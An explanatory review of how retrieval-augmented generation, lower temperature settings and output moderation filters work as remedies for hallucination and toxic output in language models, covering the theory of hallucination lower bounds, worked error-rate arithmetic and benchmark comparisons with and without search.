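# Retrieval, temperature settings and output moderation as remedies for unreliable AI output: what the evidence shows

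## How the three methods work

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and they occasionally produce hateful or dangerous text. Most developers lack the computing power and access to a model's internals needed to retrain it, so they commonly build remedies around the model instead. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's prompt before it answers. A lower temperature setting makes the choice of words less random. Output moderation screens an answer and then passes, blocks or replaces it. Because retrieval acts on the model's input, temperature on its choice of words, and moderation on the finished text, each method can only address failures that pass through the stage where it acts.

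### Generating text one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks one token, and the software appends it to the text and runs the network again. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", where a model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. No step in this procedure looks up what the bank plans. The probabilities come from patterns in the training text, and training rewards likely continuations whether or not they are correct.

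An answer is a long run of such picks, so small risks accumulate. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ten-item list in which each item has a 90% chance of being right. If the items were independent, the whole list would be right with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. They add that the items are not independent in practice, because when a model misinterprets a constraint early on, everything that depends on it tends to fail together. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to why long answers are risky.

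### False, unsupported and toxic text

Hallucination is output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. The word covers failures of both factual accuracy and faithfulness, and much of the evidence on retrieval and moderation is hard to interpret without distinguishing the two. An answer is factually accurate if it is true, and faithful if the documents supplied to the model support it, whether or not those documents are true.

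Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate the gap between faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They class the answer "Charles Dickens" as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source text. Another answer names the right author but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797". This is an extrinsic hallucination because the source does not contain that detail, though it may well be true. An answer can also be faithful to its source but wrong, as when a model repeats last year's interest rate from a bank's outdated help page.

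Fabrication is a specific answer to a question whose subject does not exist in the documents supplied. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, give a clean case: a system named the New York Stock Exchange as the listing place of a company whose listing appeared nowhere in its documents. (Their own label "fabricated content" means something else, namely unsupported additions to a question that the documents do answer.)

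Toxic output is hateful, harassing or otherwise harmful text, whether or not it is true. Accurate instructions for building a bomb are harmful even if a chemistry manual supports every line. What counts as toxic also depends on who defines it. The policy in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of moderation models, covers violence, sexual content, self-harm, unethical acts, leaks of personal data, copyright violation, and deliberate falsehoods about governments and public figures. Two studies of "toxicity" may therefore measure different things.

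### Retrieval, step by step

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. A second network turned the question into a vector of the same length. The system multiplied the two vectors together, took the best-scoring chunks (five or ten during training) and joined each to the question as input for a text generator. In one version the probability of each next token was a weighted average over the retrieved chunks:

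p(y_i | x, y_<i) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y_i | x, z, y_<i)

Here x is the question, z a retrieved chunk, y_i the next token and y_<i the tokens before it. If one chunk has a weight of 0.8 and makes a token 90% likely, and another has a weight of 0.2 and makes it 10% likely, the token's overall probability is 0.74. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together.

Commercial systems tend to have more stages. Leung and colleagues built a system to resemble them, in which the last step passes the top-ranked chunks to a language model. They catalogued what went wrong at each stage. Their examples are best read in order, because an early mistake usually becomes visible only in the final answer.

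*Splitting.* Long documents have to be split into chunks small enough to search. A cut in the wrong place loses information. When asked which platform a travel company had launched, the system replied that the documents did not specify it, because the sentence containing "online booking platform" fell just outside the chunk. Chunks that are too large bring in loosely related material. When asked about safeguarding assets, the system drew on one such chunk to describe a cleaning company's general risk plan, when it should have said that the documents held no answer.

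*Indexing.* An embedding model then computes and stores a vector for every chunk. Each vector can reflect only the words in its own chunk. When the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the passage with the explanation referred to "the country" and never named the Philippines, so it scored as barely relevant. Specialist vocabulary causes similar problems, and Leung and colleagues recommend embedding models tuned to the field. Lewis and colleagues found that replacing the index updated the system's knowledge, which implies that an index will keep supplying old facts until it is replaced.

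Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. The standard method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. Keyword search does well on names and part numbers but badly when the question and the document use different terms for the same thing. Embedding search compares vectors, so it can match a paraphrase, but it can also return on-topic passages that do not contain the answer. Many systems run both and merge the results. Neither method reliably handles a question with two subjects. When asked about the financing of two companies, the system in Leung and colleagues' test retrieved chunks about only one.

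In *reranking*, a second model scores each shortlisted chunk again. The common cross-encoder design processes the question and the chunk together, which is slower than comparing two separately computed vectors but better at telling relevant chunks from irrelevant ones. Reranking can introduce a new error by cutting a chunk that the answer needs. In one case, the question was which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found the chunk with the eight-year term, but the reranker scored it below the threshold, and the system named the defendant with four years.

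To build the prompt, software pastes the remaining chunks into a template with the question and some instructions, typically to answer only from the material provided. Including more chunks lowers the chance of leaving out the relevant one but gives the model more text to overlook. *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models often fail to use relevant material in the middle of a long input.

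When generating an answer, the model can still fail even when it has the right text. It may merge facts about two people or get a sum wrong. It may also fall back on what it learned in training, which retrieval supplements but does not remove. One answer in Leung and colleagues' collection gave a patient a history of Parkinson's disease that no retrieved record contained. Another reported that a company "did not raise any funds" in December 2018, when the documents just did not mention any fundraising that month.

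Many systems attach a source to each statement. For example, Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 describe a format for search results that developers can use to let Claude models cite them. A citation shows the reader where to look, but adding one does not test whether the cited passage supports the statement, so a reference can look correct even when the source never makes the claim.

Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to assign 832 wrong answers to the stage responsible. Splitting, searching and generating each accounted for roughly 30%. These shares are approximate, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage in only 57.8% of cases, but they give little reason to think that one stage causes most errors.

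In the process described so far, the system searches once and then answers. In what Mishra and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model issues search queries, takes in the results and either searches again or stops. A second query can recover the company that the first one missed. But each intermediate conclusion is added to the working memory that shapes the next step, so a mistaken conclusion can misdirect later searches.

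### Temperature

Temperature (T) is the number that divides a model's token scores before they become probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives that token's probability, which is about 67% for the first token. At T = 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the first token's probability rises to about 87%.

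| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. In practice, that setting means greedy decoding, which always chooses the highest-scoring token.

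The odds of token i over token j are exp((z_i − z_j)/T), so changing the temperature changes the size of the odds but not the tokens' ranking. In the Bank of Canada sentence, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "raise" from 0.6 to 0.78 and lowers that of "cut" from 0.3 to 0.20, regardless of what the bank later does. A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable, which helps anyone who has to audit it, but makes it more accurate only to the extent that the top-ranked token was the right one. Freeman and colleagues decline to count temperature as a way of reducing hallucination.

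Some newer models discourage or ignore custom temperature settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on mathematics and reasoning. For a later model, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation states that the system ignores custom values for temperature, and also for top-k and top-p, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, lists temperature as unsupported and ignored in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude 5 Sonnet, in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* respectively. An application that sends T = 0 to a model that ignores temperature may get no error message.

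### Output moderation

A moderated system does not send the model's answer straight to the user. It first passes the answer to a classifier, which returns a score or a label, and a threshold converts the score into a decision. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the rule for harmful text as

d = 1 if p(unsafe | x, y) ≥ η, otherwise d = 0

where x is the user's question, y the answer so far and η the threshold. A result of 0 releases the text. A result of 1 triggers whatever the developer has chosen: a stock refusal message, an edited version, or a fresh attempt by the model. Fresh attempts fit badly with greedy decoding, because the same prompt leads back to much the same answer unless the system changes the prompt or raises the temperature.

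A guard model is a classifier, often itself a language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard is a typical example. Its prompt contains the moderation policy, the list of harm categories and the conversation, and the model outputs a label, a category and whether the answer was a refusal. It also has a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Developers can treat such text as unsafe by using strict mode or as safe by using loose mode. The Qwen Team arrived at the middle label after noticing that the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training data affected how the model classified borderline text. A guard's strictness therefore depends on its training data as well as the written policy.

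Groundedness checks test whether an answer's claims are supported by its sources, so unlike a guard model, they need those sources as an input. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the manual for a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the example of a question about Japan and a source that reads "London is the capital of UK. Tokyo is the capital of Japan." The answer "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" gets a high grounding score but a low score on a separate test of relevance. If the developer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the service blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either test. Raising these thresholds makes the filter stricter, whereas raising the guard model's η makes that filter more lenient.

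In a subtler example from AWS, a bank's documents list 23.99% as the charge for late credit-card payments. An answer that gives 23.99% as the card's *transaction* charge is ungrounded, even though the number appears in the source. To catch such errors, a check has to compare statements rather than just match words or figures. Microsoft described its check in 2024 as a language model tuned for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text entails a claim, refutes it or is neutral about it. Claims the text refutes correspond to intrinsic hallucinations, and claims the text is neutral about correspond to extrinsic ones.

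How much support a statement needs is a design choice. In AWS's older "Classic" tier, even a reasonable inference or a conversational phrase lowers the score, while the newer "Standard" tier allows for reasoning. The check compares the output only with the source, not with outside facts. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documentation describes an optional feature that rewrites unsupported text to match the source, for example by changing a patient's name in a summary from Kevin to Jane. If the source had the wrong name, the feature would replace a correct name with an incorrect one, so Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current.

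#### Screening a whole answer or a stream

Most chat products display text as the model generates it, which complicates moderation. The safest but slowest approach is to hold back the whole answer until the check has finished. This is the default in OpenAI's moderation toolkit, according to its documentation page *Streaming vs Blocking*. The toolkit also has a faster option that shows text to the user immediately while the checks run, but OpenAI warns that violating content may appear briefly before a check triggers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a compromise in which the system scans each chunk of text before releasing it. AWS also offers an asynchronous mode, which sends each chunk immediately and can block only the chunks that come after a detection.

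Checks can run after every token, after every sentence or once at the end. Token-by-token checks react soonest but have to judge fragments. Yu and colleagues argue for checking after every sentence. Their system holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer and checks it while the model generates the next, so the user notices a wait only at the start.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests whether a guard can keep up with a model by dividing the guard's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. The paper measured two Llama 3 models, and the smaller needed 9.8 milliseconds per token while the larger needed 99.2. A hypothetical guard that takes 30 milliseconds per decision would therefore lag behind the smaller model, with a ratio of about 3, but keep up with the larger one, with a ratio of about 0.3.

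Some properties can only be judged once an answer is complete. AWS counts a response as relevant if any chunk of it is relevant, so a streaming system can deliver an entire irrelevant answer before marking it irrelevant.

### Counting the errors

Every check makes two kinds of mistakes. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs that a check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Abstention, or declining to answer, needs to be counted separately because it is correct when the evidence is missing but unhelpful when the evidence is available. The invented figures below are for 1,000 questions put to a system with retrieval and a groundedness check.

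| What the model did | Reached the user | Blocked by the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a good answer | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Gave a bad answer | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Abstained, documents lacked the answer | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Abstained, documents held the answer | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The miss rate is 20% (20 of 100), and the false-alarm rate is 5% (40 of 800). Bad answers fell from 100 to 20, and good answers fell from 800 to 760. A blocked good answer and a needless abstention both leave the person asking without an answer that the documents could have supplied, which happened to 80 people in this example. A stricter threshold would usually catch some of the 20 misses but raise the number of false alarms above 40.

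Many studies of filters report a single F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged outputs that were bad) with recall (the share of bad outputs that were flagged, or one minus the miss rate). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Here precision is 80 out of 120, or 0.67, recall is 0.80, and F1 is about 0.73. The score doesn't show whether a filter tends to miss bad outputs or flag good ones, and it changes with the proportion of bad outputs in the test. If only 10 of 900 answers were bad, the same filter would flag 8 of them along with about 45 good ones, and precision would drop to 0.15.

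For streaming, Yu and colleagues count a false alarm whenever the moderator flags a safe answer at any point. This is a harder test than a single check at the end. If a moderator checked after each sentence with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would wrongly stop 14% of safe 15-sentence answers if the checks were independent. They aren't, since each check includes all the text from the one before, but repeated checks should still produce more false alarms than a single one.

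In a system that combines methods, each mitigation is called a layer. Correlated failure means that two layers fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. A second check with a 20% miss rate, applied to the 20 bad answers that got past the first, would let 4 through if its misses were unrelated to the first check's, and all 20 if both checks missed the same cases. Researchers measure what each layer contributes by ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component at a time.

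### What each method can reach

The way each method works rules out some effects before anything is measured. A groundedness check needs documents to compare an answer with, and a guard model cannot verify an ordinary factual claim without sources. The table shows which failures each method can affect at all, which is a much weaker claim than saying the method prevents them.

| Method | False claims | Claims the documents do not support | Toxic text |
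|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Yes, if the documents are correct and the search finds them | Yes: it supplies the supporting text, though the model may depart from it | Not by design; a toxic document can add to the problem |
| Lower temperature | Only where sampling would have strayed from a correct top-ranked token | Only where sampling would have strayed from a supported top-ranked token | Only where sampling would have strayed from a harmless top-ranked token |
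| Guard model | No, apart from falsehoods that its policy lists as harmful | No | Yes |
| Groundedness check | Indirectly, if the documents are correct | Yes | No; harmful text that the documents support can pass |

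## What theory predicts for each method

Theory can show what a method could achieve under stated assumptions. For hallucination, researchers have proved lower bounds, which are error rates that a certain kind of model cannot get below. For temperature and moderation, short calculations are enough to work out what the method could achieve. None of these results gives any product's actual error rate, because that depends on quantities the theory takes as given: how often each fact appears in the training text, how often the top-ranked token is right, and how many outputs are harmful.

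### The lower bounds on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model trained only on true statements can still be bound to generate false ones. Their theorem covers facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, but not facts that follow from rules, such as 17 being less than 252,395.

The proof rests on idealised assumptions. It assumes that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that each contains at most one fact and no errors. It also assumes that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that every claim absent from the training text is equally likely to be true, so the model cannot pick out the true ones.

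The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, which explains why it makes claims that were not in its training text. Calibration here means that the claims a model generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability. If half of all lunch reports in real text are missing from the training data, about half of the lunch reports a calibrated model generates will also be missing from it, and nearly all of those will be false.

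Nobody can observe the missing facts directly, but an estimator due to Alan Turing gets around this. If a fifth of the records in a large sample describe things that appear in it exactly once, the next record has roughly a one-in-five chance of describing something new. The simplest version of the theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300·F/H − 7/√n

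where M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C the model's miscalibration, F the number of facts, H the number of possible falsehoods and n the number of training documents. Facts that the training text repeats do not add to M, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to get them wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". They compared generating text with the in some sense easier task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. In their test, half the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are picked at random from E possible errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test by labelling a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E.

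Both kinds of classification mistake imply generated errors. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the error's weight of 1/(2E) in the test. Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model must spend about 30% of its output on statements with similarly low probabilities, and few of those can be true when errors far outnumber truths. Putting the two together gives

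error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at the 1/E threshold.

For arbitrary facts, the minimum hallucination rate of a base model (one trained only to predict text) is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The full formula subtracts corrections, which are not always small. In this example, with 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million training examples but only 8% for one million.

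### Why "I don't know" escapes the bounds

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and abstains on everything else. Kalai and colleagues use such a program to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The program does not contradict their theorem because it is badly calibrated. It abstains on many birthdays for which real text gives dates, so δ, the theorem's measure of miscalibration, is large and the lower bound on errors falls to zero. Training after the base stage can also make a model less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

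Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which it should answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

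The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), tests this trade on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers applied a procedure that made four models abstain more often. Judging by the scores, one model went from 71% right and 28% wrong to 61% right and 9% wrong. Accuracy fell for all four, so a developer who optimised for accuracy alone would have rejected a change that removed two-thirds of that model's errors.

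A model can withhold its wrong answers without losing many right ones only if its confidence separates the two, and calibration does not guarantee that. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. They also simulated a more realistic model with good calibration and a 25% error rate. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers.

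The result depends on a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The simulated model scored 0.71. Yona and colleagues report that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and even at 0.85 a model would withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share would drop below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Abstention therefore escapes the lower bounds, but with the confidence signals now available it would withhold many right answers.

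### Objections and tests

The original theorem depends on calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a similar result without it. Under the same basic assumptions, a model that innovates, meaning that it generates statements outside its training data, will very probably hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration is therefore not enough to solve the problem, and more training data alone does not solve it either as long as the model keeps innovating.

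This result relies on the assumption that unseen claims are all equally likely to be true, which fails when a model can infer new truths. The framework also defines truth unusually. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a fact is any statement that appears somewhere in Wikipedia, and anything else counts as a hallucination even if it is correct. A hallucination in this sense is closer to an unsupported claim than to a factual error.

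Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that missing facts only partly explain confident falsehoods. They derive such falsehoods from limited memory, even assuming that the model has seen every fact, the data contain no errors and abstention is allowed. They compare the model to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set but occasionally reports that an item was added when it wasn't. When facts are rare among plausible claims, the memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the confidence scores of facts and those of falsehoods.

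If the model accepts every fact and a fraction ε of falsehoods, the formula reduces to log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Accepting 1% of falsehoods takes about 6.6 bits, and each halving of that rate takes one more bit. A model with 5.5 bits per fact could recall everything and accept 2.2% of falsehoods, or forget 10% of the facts and accept 1% of falsehoods. Changing the confidence threshold can reduce forgetting or false acceptance, but not both at once. Guo and Li prove that, under the loss function normally used in training, the best use of limited memory is to give some falsehoods the same confidence as facts. They observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers.

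Other work tries to prove that hallucination is inevitable for any computable model. Xu and colleagues did so in 2024 by constructing a world in which every language model makes infinitely many errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts the proof as formally valid but rejects its definition, under which any error is a hallucination. It adds that a model could avoid many of these supposedly inevitable wrong answers by answering "I don't know". The objection seems right, because a proof that every model gets some questions wrong has little bearing on how often a model errs on the questions people ask.

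Kalai and Vempala's lower bound is more useful because it concerns a rate. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts and varying the share that appeared exactly once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, in some cases as few as 5%, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. Both results fit the bound. But the exact relationship varied so much between models and data sets that Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide to what matters rather than a formula for predicting error rates.

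### What follows for retrieval

The bounds arise because the model lacks information or the memory to store it, and retrieval supplies information from outside. Kalai and Vempala conclude that their analysis justifies consulting a database of facts during generation, even one built entirely from the training data. Invented references show why a model might need to look up text it has already processed. Books and papers often appear many times in training data, on CVs, in indexes and in other papers' bibliographies, so few of them are singletons and the lower bound gives no reason to expect errors. Models have invented references anyway. The *Nature* paper suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database, and Guo and Li's memory argument leads to the same conclusion.

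Retrieval should help most with facts that are rare in the training text or poorly stored, and least with facts that the model already reproduces reliably, such as Einstein's birthday.

Theory predicts much less about what the model does with the documents. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict or embellish a source it has been given, because a system able to check an answer against that source could filter out the mistakes. There is therefore no known minimum rate for these errors, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will be faithful to the source or that a check will work.

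Kalai and colleagues also warn that search does not prevent every error. When a search finds nothing useful, a model trained to maximise benchmark scores still has an incentive to guess, so a retrieval system would still produce fabrications. Search also does not help when the error is a miscalculation rather than a lack of information. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that some real-world questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's search abilities. Yona and colleagues argue that a model that estimates its own uncertainty poorly cannot judge when to search, or how much weight to give a document that conflicts with what it learned in training.

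### Temperature never changes the ranking

Dividing every token's score by the same positive temperature T does not change the order of the scores, so a wrong token that ranks first at T = 1 ranks first at every temperature.

When only two tokens are possible and one has probability p at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If a model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the more likely token to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Whether this makes the output more or less accurate depends on whether the more likely token is correct.

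| Temperature | Error if the wrong token has 0.6 | Error if the right token has 0.6 | Average over equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| T = 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| T = 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

An experiment that reported only the average error rate would show no effect, even though the rate had changed on every question, rising to 100% on half of them and falling to 0% on the rest.

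If the two cases are equally common, the model is overconfident, because the tokens it gives a 60% probability are right only half the time. In a calibrated model, those tokens would be right 60% of the time, and lowering the temperature would help somewhat, reducing average error from 48% at T = 1 to 46% at T = 0.5 and 40% at T = 0. Error could not fall below 40% this way, because the wrong token would still rank first on 40% of questions.

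Lowering the temperature does little to help with facts the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. If a model spread its probability almost evenly over 365 dates, greedy decoding would pick the same date every time, with about the same 1-in-365 chance of being right as a random pick. A user could easily mistake that consistency for knowledge. A lower temperature does help when the model ranks "I don't know" first, because it makes abstention more likely.

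The ranking argument applies to single tokens but not to whole answers, because lowering the temperature can make a model's most probable answer less likely than others. Suppose an answer can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. At T = 1, the B answer is the most likely, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each A answer. At T = 0.5, the B answer falls to about 0.31 and each A answer rises to about 0.35.

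The same arithmetic applies to toxic output. If a harmful token has a probability of 1% and the only alternative is harmless, its probability drops to about 0.01% at T = 0.5. But if the prompt has made the harmful token the most likely one, lowering the temperature increases its probability.

### Moderation and the rarity of harmful output

Filtering also has formal limits. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that automated hallucination detection is impossible for a detector that learns only from correct examples, but possible once experts supply labelled errors. In practice, a more pressing constraint on filters for toxic text is that most outputs are harmless.

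Suppose a service produces one million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter misses 10% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%, because the 1% false-alarm rate applies to 999 times as many outputs as the miss rate does. The filter still reduces the share of harmful text among released outputs from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900, but it also blocks roughly 1% of harmless answers.

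The same filter would be far more precise on a test set that was half harmful, where about 99% of its flags would be right. If 10% of outputs were harmful, 91% of its flags would be right. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product unless the two have similar proportions of harmful text.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two rows show the same filter at invented thresholds.

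| Threshold | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one catches 200 more harmful outputs and flags 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 45 for each extra catch. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches only 70 more and flags about 571 harmless outputs for each. The best setting therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If letting one harmful output through is as bad as blocking 10 harmless ones, the lenient threshold does the least damage. If it is as bad as blocking 100, the middle threshold does, and at 1,000 the strict one does. A company that uses the same threshold for bomb-making instructions and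 mild insults is treating them as equally bad to miss.

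## Experiments with and without retrieval

The most direct test of retrieval is to give one model the same questions with and without retrieved documents. Shuster and colleagues tested chatbots this way in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) and found that retrieval made them hallucinate less. Most later experiments also found a reduction, but its size varies widely, and in some tests retrieval made the answers worse.

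In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti give an example of retrieval working as intended. The queen who launched the Danish royal yacht *Dannebrog* was also queen of another country between 1918 and 1944, and they asked three small open models which country it was. Without documents, one answer was that there was no record of such a queen. With documents, one of the models identified her as Alexandrine of Mecklenburg-Schwerin and correctly answered Iceland.

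### Search switched on and off

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder comparison in *HalluHard*. Their 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model adds two follow-up questions to each, and the instructions require a citation for every factual claim. An automated judge looks up the cited source, reading the full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source is wrong, does not exist or does not support the claim. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it relies on a package or function that does not exist.

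| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

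Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But the rate rose for GPT-5.2 on law and for Claude on programming. Both increases were small, and the judge is imperfect. In a check of about 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The rates also overstate how often the models made false statements, because a true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination.

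For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured wrong or invented references separately from content that the cited source did not support. Search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Unsupported content was harder to remove, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, whereas Claude relied more on encyclopedias. In a typical error, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

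Short questions with one fixed answer are much easier. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 thinking with web search reaches 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the maximum for a test in which about 3% of the items are faulty. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's long, cited answers on specialist subjects are reliable.

Whether retrieval helps can depend on the search tool. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests models on facts that change quickly. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, improved with all three tools, reaching 42.4% with OpenAI's search, 40.3% with Tavily and 31.9% with DuckDuckGo. Results for one pairing of model and search tool may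 therefore not carry over to another.

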